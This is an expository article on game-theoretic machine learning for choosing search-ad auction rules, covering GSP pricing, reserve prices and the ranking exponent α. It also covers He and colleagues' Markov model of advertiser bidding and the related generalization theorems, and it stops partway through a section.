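# Game-theoretic machine learning: learning auction rules when bidders respond to them

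## How ad auctions work and why bids change when the rules change

Game-theoretic machine learning is a method for choosing auction rules from data when bidders will react to the rules chosen. The company that runs the auction first models how bidders change their bids, then looks for the rules that would do best on the predicted bids. An ordinary learning method would use the recorded bids instead. *A Game-theoretic Machine Learning Approach for Revenue Maximization in Sponsored Search* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) named the approach and applied it to advertising on search engines. Other companies that sell advertising have dealt with the same problem in other ways.

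### How a search engine sells an ad

When a web user types a query, the search engine has a few positions for ads next to the results, usually fewer than the number of advertisers who want them. An auction decides which advertiser gets each position and at what price. The advertisers are the bidders, and the search engine is the platform, which runs the auction and sets the rules. Each bidder names the most it will pay for one click on its ad, and it pays nothing if nobody clicks. After each period, it receives a performance report with figures such as the number of times its ad appeared, the number of clicks, and the average cost per click. It may then change its bid. The literature treats web users' searches and clicks as random rather than strategic.

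GoTo.com introduced auctions of this kind in 1998. It ranked ads by bid and charged each winner the amount it had bid. Bidders changed their bids constantly. Search engines have since altered both how they rank ads and how they set prices.

Ranking ads by bid alone can favor a high bid on an ad nobody clicks, which earns the platform nothing. Platforms therefore multiply each bid by a quality score, usually based on the predicted probability of a click, and rank the ads by the product. He et al. describe several versions of this score. Yahoo in the early 2000s gave every ad the same score, which amounts to ranking by bid. Other search engines later used the predicted click probability. A more flexible version raises that probability to a power α, so that α = 0 ranks ads by bid alone and α = 1 gives the click probability its full weight. Changing α changes the order of the ads and their prices.

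Prices follow from the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each clicked ad pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. For an ad in position j:

price per click = (bid × quality score of the ad in position j + 1) ÷ (own quality score)

Take three bidders, two positions, and quality scores equal to the predicted click probability in the top position.

| Bidder | Bid per click | Quality score | Bid × score | Position | Price per click |
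|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | $1.50 |
| B | $3.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2 | $1.60 |
| C | $1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | none | none |

A wins the top position although B bids more. A pays 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = $1.50 per click, and B pays 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = $1.60. If an ad in the lower position draws half the clicks it would at the top, then over 1,000 searches A gets 100 clicks, B gets 25, and the platform collects $150 + $40 = $190.

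The platform can also set a reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts. A reserve of $1.80 excludes C, and A and B both pay $1.80 per click because any lower bid would have excluded them too. The platform collects $225. A reserve of $2.50 also excludes A, so B moves to the top and gets 50 clicks at $2.50 each, and the total falls to $125. A reserve raises the price of the clicks the platform sells but risks losing some sales. All these figures assume that nobody changes their bid.

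### Why the bids do not stay put

Suppose each of the three bidders bids what a click is worth to it. A then gains ($2.00 − $1.50) × 100 = $50 from the top position. If it lowered its bid to $1.40, it would slip to second place, pay only $0.80 per click, and gain $1.20 × 50 = $60. So A has a reason to bid less than its value. Once it does, B is in the top position, paying $2.80 for clicks worth $3.00 to it, and would do better to cut its bid to, say, $2.50 and go back to second place. A would then return to the top, paying $1.25 per click.

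The bids stop changing at $1.40, $2.50 and $1.00. This is an equilibrium, because none of the three bidders can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. (When bidders don't know one another's values, the definition applies to their strategies, which are rules that set a bid for each value a bidder might have.) The ads are in the same order as in the table, but the platform now collects $165, down from $190.

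Revenue, the total that bidders pay the platform, has fallen. Welfare, the total value that the allocation creates no matter who receives it, is still 100 × $2 + 25 × $3 = $275. Payments cancel out of welfare because they only move money from bidders to the platform. A platform may tune its auction for revenue or welfare, and these goals can require different rules.

In some auctions a bidder has no reason to shade its bid. The standard example is the second-price auction for a single item, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding above its value changes the result only when the best rival bid lies between its value and its bid, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Bidding below its value changes the result only when the bidder loses an item it could have won at a profit. Bidding its true value is therefore a best choice whatever the others do. A mechanism (a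 set of rules that turns bids into an allocation and payments) is truthful if it has this property. GSP resembles the second-price auction but is not truthful, as A's behaviour shows. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, found that truth-telling is not an equilibrium of GSP, and that in general no bidding strategy is best whatever rivals do.

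Truthful auctions also help the platform's own analysts. Some platforms have replaced GSP with the truthful Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each winner for the value its presence takes from the other bidders. The course slides *357 Lecture 7* give Google's AdSense network in 2012 and the search engine Yandex in 2015 as examples. They list easier revenue estimates and faster testing of reserve prices among the reasons sellers prefer the truthful auction. Display ad exchanges, by contrast, moved from second-price to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid and every sensible bidder therefore shades, bidding less than the ad slot is worth to it.

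### Two older ways of tuning an auction

One approach derives the auction rule from equilibrium theory. The designer assumes what bidders know and want, works out the equilibrium under each candidate rule, and picks the rule whose equilibrium earns the most. Lahaie and Pennock (2007) compared ranking rules by the revenue of their worst equilibrium within a certain class. More recently, *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) showed that a search auction in which winners pay their own bids can have a stable equilibrium if quality scores vary at random, and that it may then earn substantially more than GSP.

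This approach accounts for how bidders react, but it requires strong assumptions about them. He et al. object that the models usually assume advertisers know the mechanism and one another's values, or at least the distribution of those values, whereas a real advertiser sees only its own bids and its own performance report. The models also assume that every advertiser finds the best response, but in practice some adjust their bids all the time and others hardly ever do.

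The other tradition comes from machine learning and makes almost no assumptions about what bidders think. It uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which computes the average loss each option would have had on a sample and chooses the option with the lowest average. For an auction, the sample is the log of past bids, the options are candidate rules, and the loss is minus revenue or minus welfare. According to He and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2009) used historical bids to choose ranking rules for revenue and relevance together.

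The most carefully argued case is that of Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2013), in *Learning Algorithms for Second-Price Auctions with Reserve*. They learn a reserve price for a second-price auction from logged pairs of highest and second-highest bids, b₁ and b₂. With a reserve r the revenue from one auction is

- b₂ if r is below b₂,
- r if r lies between b₂ and b₁,
- 0 if r is above b₁.

For bids of 10 and 4, a reserve of 3 brings in 4, a reserve of 8 brings in 8, and a reserve of 11 brings in nothing. The loss is minus the revenue, and the reserve may depend on features of the auction, such as what the platform knows about the web user. The sudden drop to zero makes the average loss hard to minimise, and much of the paper deals with this problem. The auction is truthful, meaning that bidders bid what the item is worth to them whatever the reserve, so the paper can reuse old bids under a new reserve.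 For this reason, *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* (2014) classes the paper with the equilibrium tradition even though the procedure is plain ERM, since the two classes overlap exactly when the mechanism is truthful.

The justification does not extend to GSP, where bids depend on the rule. Even in a second-price auction, it applies only to bidders who think about one sale at a time. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning in repeated auctions* that a bidder who returns many times may bid below its value to influence the rule that the seller will learn.

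Outside truthful auctions, ERM on a log can mislead because bids change when the mechanism changes, which He and colleagues call the second-order effect. In the example of the three search advertisers, the log contains their settled bids of $1.40, $2.50 and $1.00, and the platform earns $165 per 1,000 searches. An analyst who replays this log with a reserve of $1.80 finds that A drops out, leaving only B, with 50 clicks at $1.80 each. Revenue falls to $90, so the analyst would reject the reserve. But a click is worth $2.00 to A, which would rather raise its bid to $1.80 than leave the auction. If it does, both ads stay and pay $1.80 per click, and revenue is $225.

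### Two bidders in a first-price auction

We can calculate the size of the error exactly in a small textbook case. Two bidders compete for one item in a first-price auction. Each knows its own value v, which is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An unsold item is worth nothing to the seller.

If there is no reserve and the rival bids half its value, a bid of s wins whenever the rival's value is below 2s. This has probability 2s (for s up to ½), so the expected gain for a bidder with value v is (v − s) × 2s. The gain is largest at s = v/2, where its derivative, 2v − 4s, is zero. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude from this calculation in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the seller receives half of it,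 so expected revenue is 1/3.

If the seller logs these bids and uses ERM to choose a reserve r, it will choose a reserve of zero. With the logged bids held fixed, a reserve cannot raise any payment, because the winner pays its own bid regardless. It can only cancel sales where the higher bid is below r. The average revenue computed from the log is (1 − 8r³)/3 for r up to ½, and zero beyond that because nobody has bid more than ½, so revenue is highest at r = 0. A longer log would not change this, because the formula already assumes an infinite one.

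Real bidders would answer the reserve. Those with values below r stay out. For the others Riley and Samuelson, in *Optimal Auctions* (1981), derived a general bidding formula, which in this case gives

b(v) = v/2 + r²/(2v)  for v ≥ r.

The formula is an equilibrium. If the rival follows it and a bidder with value v bids as if its value were x, for some x of at least r, the bidder wins with probability x and then pays x/2 + r²/(2x). Its expected gain is therefore vx − x²/2 − r²/2, which is largest at x = v and is not negative there when v is at least r. With a reserve of 0.5, a bidder with value 0.5 raises its bid from 0.25 to 0.5, and one with value 0.8 raises it from 0.4 to about 0.56. Even a bidder with value 1, whose old bid already met the reserve, goes from 0.5 to 0.625 because its rival now bids higher.

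Revenue follows in two lines. A bidder with value v ≥ r wins with probability v and so pays v²/2 + r²/2 on average. Averaging over all values from r to 1, counting those below r as paying nothing, and doubling for two bidders gives

R(r) = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³.

Expected revenue is greatest at r = ½, where it equals 5/12, a quarter more than without a reserve. The item goes unsold one time in four, but the average price when it sells rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

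| Reserve price | Revenue computed from frozen bids | Revenue after bidders respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.333 |

If we assume the logged bids stay the same, we predict zero revenue from the best reserve price. More generally, Feng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020) state in *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* that a reserve price increases revenue in a first-price auction if and only if it induces higher bids.

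If the same two bidders take part in a second-price auction, they bid their values and the log records those values. The revenue that ERM computes from a large log is then the function R(r) above, so ERM would find the reserve of ½ without any model of behaviour. The bidders and the learning method are the same as before, so the difference comes from the payment rule, which determines how a logged bid relates to the bidder's value.

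The best reserve also depends on the platform's goal. Nedelec and colleagues calculate welfare for two such bidders in a second-price auction. Their figures also hold for the first-price auction, because both formats with the same reserve sell to the same bidder in the same cases. The reserve of ½ lowers welfare from 2/3 to 7/12 and halves each bidder's expected gain, from 1/6 to 1/12. A platform that cared only about welfare would want no reserve here, which ERM on frozen first-price bids would also have chosen, though only by luck.

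The example does not prove that reserves should be high, because the equilibrium formula assumes a lot about bidders: they know the reserve, the number of rivals and the distribution of their values, and each expects the others to calculate the same way. If bidders did not react at all, the middle column of the table would be correct and a reserve of ½ would destroy the seller's revenue. Real bidders fall somewhere between these two cases, and they take time to adjust. Feng and colleagues note that a bidder who wins too few auctions because of a reserve may raise its bid over hours or over weeks. The choice of reserve therefore depends on how far and how fast bidders respond, which has to be measured.

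### The problem in general form

He and colleagues treat the choice of mechanism as a bi-level optimisation, an optimisation (the outer level) whose objective depends on the solution of another problem (the inner level). In notation close to that of *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning*, let a stand for a mechanism from a set A of candidates, bₜ for the bids in period t, uₜ for what web users do in that period, and L for the loss, which is minus revenue or minus welfare. ERM on a log of T periods solves

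minimise over a in A:  (1/T) Σₜ L(a, bₜ, uₜ).

The bi-level version replaces the logged bids with bids that depend on the mechanism under test:

minimise over a in A:  (1/T) Σₜ L(a, bₜ(a), uₜ),

where bₜ(a) are the bids that a behaviour model predicts under mechanism a. In words, choose the mechanism with the lowest average loss on the bids that bidders would make under that mechanism. In the first-price example A is the set of reserves from 0 to 1, the inner level supplies the formula v/2 + r²/(2v), and the outer level maximises R(r). Web users' behaviour stays outside the loop, since it is random in the model and does not answer to the auction rule.

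The inner level, which produces bₜ(a), can be a model fitted to data. The platform uses a log of bids, the performance reports that followed them, and the next bids to look for the function that best predicts the next bid from the previous bid and its report. *Agent Behavior Prediction and Its Generalization Analysis* (2014) formulates this as an ERM problem with prediction error as the loss, so the whole procedure contains one ERM problem inside another. This approach does not require assuming that advertisers are clever. Its weakness is that the log normally comes from one mechanism, while the platform wants predictions for others.

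The inner level of the bi-level problem can also be an equilibrium. The bids bₜ(a) are then such that no bidder would gain by changing their bid alone under mechanism a, and the older game-theoretic designs become special cases. This lets the platform reason about rules it has never used, but it must know or estimate the bidders' values and be able to compute the equilibrium. The equilibrium is easy to compute for the two uniform bidders. But when bidders in a first-price auction have different value distributions, Nedelec and colleagues explain, their strategies satisfy a system of coupled differential equations that is hard to solve numerically.

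In other work, the inner level is a learning algorithm. Each bidder follows a procedure for revising its bid after each round, and bₜ(a) is the resulting path of bids. A and B followed such a procedure in the GSP example, where each in turn switched to a bid that was better for it given the other's. The bids may settle into an equilibrium, as theirs did, or keep changing. This approach suits markets in which software places the bids, because the modeled procedure can then be close to the one the software uses.

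With any of these inner levels, every candidate mechanism needs its own set of bids. A platform that tests a thousand reserve prices on a log can reuse the same log for each one, but in the bi-level problem it has to run a thousand simulations or solve for a thousand equilibria, unless it finds a way to share work between similar mechanisms.

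## Microsoft Research Asia, 2013: tuning a ranking rule with a model of advertisers

Di He and colleagues used the bi-level scheme to choose a single number, the exponent α. A search engine raises an ad's predicted click probability to the power α to get the ad's quality score. They fitted a statistical model of how advertisers revise their bids, used it to simulate bidding under different values of α, and kept the value with the highest average revenue, without considering welfare. Two of the four researchers worked at Peking University and two at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

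### What the exponent does

In the earlier example of three search advertisers, A's ad has a click probability of 0.10 and B's has 0.05. At α = 1, a dollar of A's bid counts as much as two dollars of B's. At α = 0.5, it counts as much as $1.41 of B's, and at α = 0 the two bids count equally per dollar. Researchers at Yahoo called lowering α below 1 "squashing" because it reduces the differences between ads. Raising α above 1 increases them, which *System and Method for Shaping Relevance Scores for Position Auctions* (Berkhin, Carson and colleagues, 2008), a Yahoo patent application, calls "overweighting" clicks.

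Squashing changes prices even when it leaves the order of the ads alone. A pays the lowest bid that keeps it ahead of B:

A's price per click = B's bid × (0.05 ÷ 0.10)^α

With bids of $2.00, $3.00 and $1.00, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 raises A's price per click from $1.50 to $1.98. B's price falls from $1.60 to $1.33, because C's ad, just below it, has a higher click probability than B's. The platform's revenue from 1,000 searches rises from $190 to $231. Below an α of about 0.585, B overtakes A. At α = 0.5, revenue is $186 and welfare drops from $275 to $250, because B's ad is worth $0.15 per view in the top position, while A's is worth $0.20.

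### Choosing α by its worst equilibrium

Those figures are for fixed bids. Lahaie and Pennock, who proposed this family of ranking rules in 2007, compared revenues at equilibrium bids. A GSP auction can have many equilibria, so they considered only symmetric ones, in which no bidder would rather have another position at the price its holder pays, adjusted for quality scores. From these they chose the one with the lowest revenue. Lahaie (2008) explains why in *An Overview of some Basic Properties of Sponsored Search Auctions*: an α that maximises this revenue maximises a lower bound on what the platform earns in any symmetric equilibrium.

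In the lowest equilibrium, the price per click in position i is

[Σ over j > i of (xⱼ₋₁ − xⱼ) × sⱼ × vⱼ] ÷ (xᵢ × sᵢ),

where v is a bidder's value per click, s its quality score, and xⱼ the clicks an ad draws in position j as a fraction of what it would draw at the top. In the example x is 1, 0.5 and 0. At α = 1, A therefore pays (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.08) ÷ 0.10 = $1.15. At that price B is indifferent between the two positions. It gains $1.40 on each of 25 clicks where it is, and in A's place it would gain $0.70 on each of 50.

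Roberts, Gunawardena and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions*, proved that such an equilibrium exists for a broad class of ranking rules that includes every α. It puts the ads in the order that truthful bids would, and charges what a truthful auction with the same ranking would charge. Applied to the three advertisers, the formula gives these results per 1,000 searches:

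| α | Top ad | A pays per click | B pays per click | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $1.15 | $1.60 | $155 | $275 |
| 0.6 | A | $1.43 | $1.33 | $176 | $275 |
| 0.5 | B | $0.89 | $2.05 | $147 | $250 |
| 0 | B | $1.00 | $1.50 | $125 | $250 |

Revenue peaks just above α = 0.585, where A's handicap is the largest that still leaves A in the top position.

An analyst who replays the settled bids from the log ($1.40, $2.50 and $1.00) will instead choose an exponent of about 0.84, because B overtakes A on those bids once α drops below that value. The predicted revenue is $177, but if the bids then settle in the lowest equilibrium for that exponent, the platform collects $162. Replaying the log amounts to assuming that A would pay no more than its shaded bid, so the analyst squashes too little. Roberts and colleagues had a similar problem with reserve prices when they replayed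 Microsoft's logs for a keyword with fewer than ten bidders. Revenue peaked at reserves that matched common bids, because those bidders then pay their full bids, but a small change in the bids would undo the gain.

The equilibrium method also has a weakness, because the best α depends on who the advertisers are and what they know. Lahaie and Pennock fitted values and click probabilities to Yahoo data for one query, and found that the best α is lower when the two are more positively correlated. An ad that is both more valuable and more clickable than its rivals faces little competition unless the platform lowers α to reduce its advantage. Vorobeychik (2009), in *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies*, repeated the comparison with bidders who know their own values but only the distribution of their rivals'. He agreed that ranking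 by bid alone earns the most when the correlation is strongly positive. But a low α also beat α = 1 in almost all his other cases, so his recommendation of a low α is broader than Lahaie and Pennock's.

Yahoo used squashing from 2007. Its chief economist, Preston McAfee, explained the reason in The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010): a bidder that was bound to lose now bids higher to displace the leader, and the leader bids higher to hold it off. Yahoo was thus counting on the second-order effect, the change in advertisers' bids. Yahoo also acknowledged that squashing can reduce advertiser and user satisfaction, and advised setting a limit on lost relevance before optimising revenue.

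An exponent below 1 can even raise welfare. Search engines estimate click probabilities from small numbers of clicks, and a very high estimate is often partly luck. In *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, Lahaie and McAfee showed that a lower exponent can correct for this. Using data on 200 Yahoo keywords from June 2010, they estimated that the welfare-maximising exponent can be well below 1. A platform that finds α = 0.7 best for revenue therefore can't assume that the choice makes advertisers worse off overall.

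### Predicting the next bid

Liu, Chen and Qin's *Mechanism Learning with Mechanism Induced Data* describes a wider research programme that gives up both the fully rational agents of game theory and the fixed data of machine learning. Instead of assuming an equilibrium, He and colleagues assume that an advertiser simply looks at its latest performance report and adjusts its bid. If it got fewer clicks than it hoped for, it probably raises the bid. If it got plenty but paid too much for each, it may lower it.

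The model turns this habit into a Markov process, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state:

P(next bid | all past bids, all past searches, the auction rule) = P(next bid | current bid, current report)

The report contains the number of impressions, the number of clicks and the average cost per click. Rivals' bids and the auction rule affect an advertiser only by changing its report. Older bids have no effect once the current bid and report are known, and the probabilities stay the same over time.

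Bids come from a finite list, because search engines set a minimum increment and nobody bids without limit. The model therefore has a transition matrix for each advertiser and each possible report. The rows are current bids, the columns are next bids, and each entry is the probability of moving from one to the other. Advertisers revise their bids independently once they have their reports, so the probability of moving from one full set of bids to another is the product of the individual probabilities.

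He and colleagues estimated these probabilities in two ways. The first was counting. For example, the estimated probability that an advertiser moves from $1.00 to $1.10 after a certain report is the share of times it did so when it had bid $1.00 and received that report. Counting makes no assumption about the shape of the response, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose there are 50 possible bids and the analyst sorts each of the three figures in the report into five levels. There are then 125 possible reports and 312,500 probabilities to estimate for each advertiser, while a log of 100 days contains only 99 daily transitions.

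The other estimate has only a few parameters. The probability of a next bid b is proportional to

exp(−(b − μ)²), for b ≥ 0,

a bell curve cut off at zero. Its centre μ is a weighted sum:

μ = w₁ × current bid + w₂ × impressions + w₃ × clicks + w₄ × average cost per click + w₅

The weights minimise the squared difference between μ and the advertiser's actual next bid. A negative w₄, for example, means expensive clicks lead to lower bids. He and colleagues found this version more efficient and more accurate than counting, and used it in the rest of the work.

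Because the width of the bell curve is fixed, the formula gives an advertiser who never changes its bid the same scatter as one who adjusts it every day. Yet one of the authors' main objections to equilibrium models was that they ignore such differences. A straight-line response also can't represent an advertiser who ignores cost up to a limit and then cuts its bid sharply. The framework could use a richer model instead. In *Predicting Advertiser Bidding Behaviors in Sponsored Search by Rationality Modeling*, for instance, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2013) predicted bid changes by modelling how rational each advertiser is.

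### A bidder with two possible bids

An example with one bidder and two possible bids shows how changing the rule changes revenue in the model. In each period the bidder pays 0.8 in total if its bid is low and 1.2 if it is high. After a low bid it switches to the high bid with probability 0.5, and after a high bid it switches to the low bid with probability 0.25.

In the long run, moves up must be as frequent as moves down. If h is the share of periods with a high bid, then 0.5 × (1 − h) = 0.25 × h, so h = 2/3. Average revenue is

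(1/3) × 0.8 + (2/3) × 1.2 = 1.067.

The platform now considers a rule that charges 1.4 at the high bid and still charges 0.8 at the low bid. On the old bids, two thirds of which were high, revenue would be (1/3) × 0.8 + (2/3) × 1.4 = 1.2. This is one eighth more than under the current rule, so ERM would select the new one.

But the bidder's report now shows a higher cost. Suppose this raises its chance of moving down from 0.25 to 0.75. The balance becomes 0.5 × (1 − h) = 0.75 × h, so the bid is high only 40% of the time, and revenue is

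0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.04.

The new rule earns less than the old one. The two would earn the same if the chance of moving down rose to 0.625, so the platform's decision depends on how strongly the bidder reacts to its cost report.

### Simulating the bids and searching for α

With many advertisers nobody can solve for the long-run shares by hand. Ten advertisers with 20 possible bids each have about ten trillion combinations of bids. He and colleagues instead simulate a long sequence of periods for each candidate α:

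1. Start from an initial set of bids.
2. Draw one period's searches at random from the log.
3. Rank the ads under the candidate α, determine the clicks, and charge GSP prices.
4. Give each advertiser its performance report.
5. Draw each advertiser's next bid from the behaviour model, and return to step 2.

The score of that α is the average revenue over the simulated periods. The simulation can run for much longer than the period the log covers because it reuses the recorded searches. Step 3 is difficult because a new α may move an ad to a position where no user saw it, and the log only records clicks on ads in the positions where they appeared. The authors avoided this problem in their experiment by using a click model instead of recorded clicks.

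A simulated average is useful only if it converges. He and colleagues proved that it does under two conditions. The first is that web users' behaviour in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution. The second, a positivity condition, is that any set of bids can follow any other in a single period with a probability above zero, averaged over what web users might do. The bids then have a stationary distribution, meaning long-run frequencies that don't depend on the starting bids. Expected revenue converges to its average under those frequencies, and the variance of the simulated revenue shrinks to zero.

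The two-state bidder meets the condition because it can change or keep its bid in either state. If it never changed its bid, it would always pay 0.8 or always pay 1.2, depending on where it started, and a longer simulation would not remove that dependence. The bell-curve model always meets the condition because it gives every bid some probability. The counting estimate may fail it because it gives zero probability to any move that is not in the log.

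The theorem guarantees that a long enough simulation will reveal the expected revenue under the model of bidders. It does not address whether real advertisers behave as the model predicts, and it gives no rate of convergence. Later papers bounded the error.

To search for the best α, the authors used genetic programming, an optimisation method modelled on evolution. It starts with a set of random candidates and scores each by its simulated revenue. It then forms a new generation by combining some candidates, altering others at random and copying a few unchanged. Methods that follow a slope are unreliable here because revenue jumps whenever two ads trade places. In the experiment, the search ran for 50 generations of 10 candidates, so it could require 500 simulations of 1,000 periods each.

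To reduce this work, the authors reuse simulated bids when the search proposes a new α within a chosen distance δ of one they have already simulated, and recalculate only the ranking, prices and revenue. With δ = 0.01 and α between 0 and 1, the search needs at most 100 simulations. A plain grid with steps of 0.01 would need about as many, so genetic programming is more than this problem requires. It would be more useful for a family of rules with several parameters. In experiments in *Multi-Score Position Auctions*, a rule that squashed only the top position beat one that squashed all positions equally, which suggests that such families are worth searching.

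Sharing bids between nearby values of α again treats bids as fixed, though only over small changes in the rule. This does little harm if advertisers would bid almost the same under the two rules, but at some values of α a tiny change has a large effect. In the example of A, B and C, revenue in the lowest equilibrium falls from $176 at α = 0.59 to $152 at α = 0.58, because B takes the top position from A between those values. Since 0.58 is within δ of 0.59, the method would evaluate it using bids made while A was still on top.

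### The experiment

He and colleagues took 300 days of logs from a commercial search engine and chose ten keywords at random. The data included the bid histories of 1,053 advertisers. The researchers could not test new auction rules on live advertisers, and the advertisers in the logs had bid under the old rule, so they simulated bid changes and clicks instead of using the recorded ones.

The first 100 days supplied estimates of click probabilities and of each advertiser's value per click, which they took to be the largest bid it had made. These days also provided the setting for the training data, a series of simulated bids under standard GSP with α = 1. The other 200 days served as the test period, with a new series of simulated bids for each auction rule. Every simulated advertiser began with its real bid from the first day and then followed one of three procedures:

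- Best-response bidders know all their rivals' bids in every round and choose the best reply to them.
- Analytical bidders know only the distributions of the number of rivals and of their bids, and maximise their expected gain.
- Stable bidders never change their bids, whatever the rule.

The authors drew the proportions of the three types at random 100 times and averaged the results. They compared their choice of α with three alternatives: standard GSP, Lahaie and Pennock's worst-case analysis, and ERM on the frozen training bids.

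| How α was chosen | Test revenue relative to standard GSP | Significantly different from GSP (p = 0.05)? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model of bidders | +8.9% | yes |
| Worst-case equilibrium | +2.2% | no |
| ERM on frozen bids | −4.8% | yes |

The Markov method also earned significantly more than worst-case analysis. The most informative result is that ERM did worse than leaving α at 1. ERM could have kept α = 1, so it must have found another value that looked at least as good on the training bids, and the advertisers' reactions then reduced revenue by more than any apparent gain. He and colleagues do not report which α each method chose, so we can't tell whether ERM squashed too little, as in the three-advertiser example, or too much.

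No real advertiser responded to any of the new rules. The experiment used real bids only as starting points and as estimates of value. Simulated bidders of the same three types produced both the bids that trained the Markov model and those that tested it. The test was still meaningful, since none of the three types follows a bell curve around a weighted sum, and best-response bidders react to rivals' bids that the model never observes. It shows that a crude behaviour model can be good enough to choose a better α when the advertisers being tested behave like those that produced the training data. But the 8.9% can't serve as a forecast for a search engine, because the gain and the loss from ERM both depend on how many advertisers react and how quickly, and the authors drew those proportions at random instead of measuring them.

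Estimating an advertiser's value from its largest logged bid adds another error, because an advertiser that shades its bids may never have bid its full value. If the log contains only A's settled bid of $1.40, the simulation will treat a click as worth $1.40 to A. A simulated A that plays its best response will then give up positions that the real A, with a value of $2.00, would pay to keep. The researchers chose the largest bid for simplicity and pointed to more elaborate methods.

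### One behaviour model for every rule

In He and colleagues' own version of the bi-level problem, slightly simplified, the platform solves

maximise over α: R(α, g, S), where g minimises L(g, S).

Here S is the log, g is the behaviour model, L is the error of its predictions on the log, and R is the average revenue in the simulation. The exponent α does not appear in L, so the best-fitting behaviour model is the same for every α. The platform can therefore fit the model once, before searching for the best α.

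In a fully nested problem, the inner solution changes with the outer choice. Worst-case equilibrium analysis is nested because each α has its own equilibrium conditions, so the analyst has to solve for a new set of bids each time. The formula above leaves the auction rule out of the inner problem, and the rule would have to be added for this method to fit He and colleagues' framework. A nested version of the learned model would fit a separate g to the bids made under each α. The platform can't do this for a rule it has never used, because it has no bids made under that rule.

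The 2013 method predicts different bids for different rules because a new α changes the reports in the simulation, and the fixed model turns the new reports into new bids. This takes much less computation than solving the inner problem again for each candidate, but it assumes that an advertiser who receives a given report reacts the same way under any rule. An advertiser might instead learn that the search engine now gives less credit for a high click probability, and change its bidding before its costs change.

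Even if the assumption is correct, a log from a single rule may not be enough to learn how advertisers react to cost. In the two-state example, the low bid always costs 0.8 under the old rule and the high bid always costs 1.2. The bidder is more likely to bid high after a high bid than after a low one, but we can't separate the effect of the bid from the effect of the cost using this log. Let h be 1 after a high bid and 0 after a low one, and let c be the cost in the report. The following three formulas all fit the old log perfectly, giving a 0.5 probability of bidding high after a low bid and 0.75 after a high one, but their predictions for the new price of 1.4 differ widely.

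| Probability that the next bid is high | Same probability after a high bid costing 1.4 | Predicted revenue under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.25h | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 + 0.625(c − 0.8) | 0.875 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 + 1.25h − 2.5(c − 0.8) | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The platform would adopt the new rule under the first two formulas and keep the old one, which earns 1.067, under the third. More data of the same kind would not help it decide.

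Real logs are less extreme than this, because rivals change their bids, so the same bid costs different amounts on different days. This variation gives the fitting procedure some evidence about the effect of cost, but only over the range of costs that occurred under the old rule. A large change in α can take advertisers outside that range. All the training bids in the experiment came from auctions with α = 1, so predictions for exponents far from 1 depended heavily on the weighted sum continuing to hold.

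## The 2014 and 2015 theorems: when the learned rule can be trusted

A platform that picks the rule with the best average needs some assurance that this average is close to what the rule would earn. Learning theory provides it when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the set of candidate rules is not too rich. Averages over a long sample then come close to their expected values for all candidates at once. Bids do not meet the first condition, because an advertiser's bid today depends on its bid yesterday, and the distribution of bids depends on the rule that the platform is trying to choose.

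When bids depend on earlier bids, a log contains less information than the same number of independent days would. In the earlier example, the bidder with two possible bids moved up with probability 0.5 and down with probability 0.25. Its successive bids have a correlation of 0.25, so 300 days of them give about as precise an estimate of the long-run share of high bids as 180 independent days would. If the bidder reacted more slowly, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, it would still bid high two thirds of the time, but the correlation would be 0.97 and 300 days would give no more precision than five independent days.

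Dependence on the rule is harder to handle, because the log contains bids made under only one rule and the platform needs averages for all the others. Two papers from the group behind the 2013 method address these problems in turn. *Agent Behavior Prediction and Its Generalization Analysis* is about learning how bidders behave under the current rule. *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning*, a 2015 conference paper, is about choosing a new rule.

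### A log of bids as a Markov chain

The transition probabilities in the 2013 behaviour model depend on the latest performance reports, so they change from day to day with web users' searches and clicks. This makes the model a Markov chain in a random environment. The usual convergence theorems for learning from Markov chains require fixed transition probabilities, so they don't apply directly.

*Agent Behavior Prediction and Its Generalization Analysis* gets around this by grouping three things into one state: the report, the bids that led to it, and the bids that followed it. The probability of moving from state (j, p, q) to state (k, m, n) is

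P(report k after bids m) × P(next bids n after bids m and report k), if m = q,

and zero otherwise, because the bids that end one state must begin the next. Suppose an advertiser has just moved from $1.00 to $1.10. If a bid of $1.10 brings a report of many clicks 30% of the time, and the advertiser then keeps its bid with probability 0.8, the next state is (many clicks, $1.10, $1.10) with probability 0.24. The date does not enter the calculation, since web users' behaviour in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution. The larger chain is therefore an ordinary one.

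Two assumptions ensure that this chain settles into stable long-run frequencies. First, if advertisers kept receiving the same report, their bids could still move from any combination to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. Second, every report is possible after every combination of bids. Together these let the chain reach any state, because the same report can keep arriving until the bids reach the required combination.

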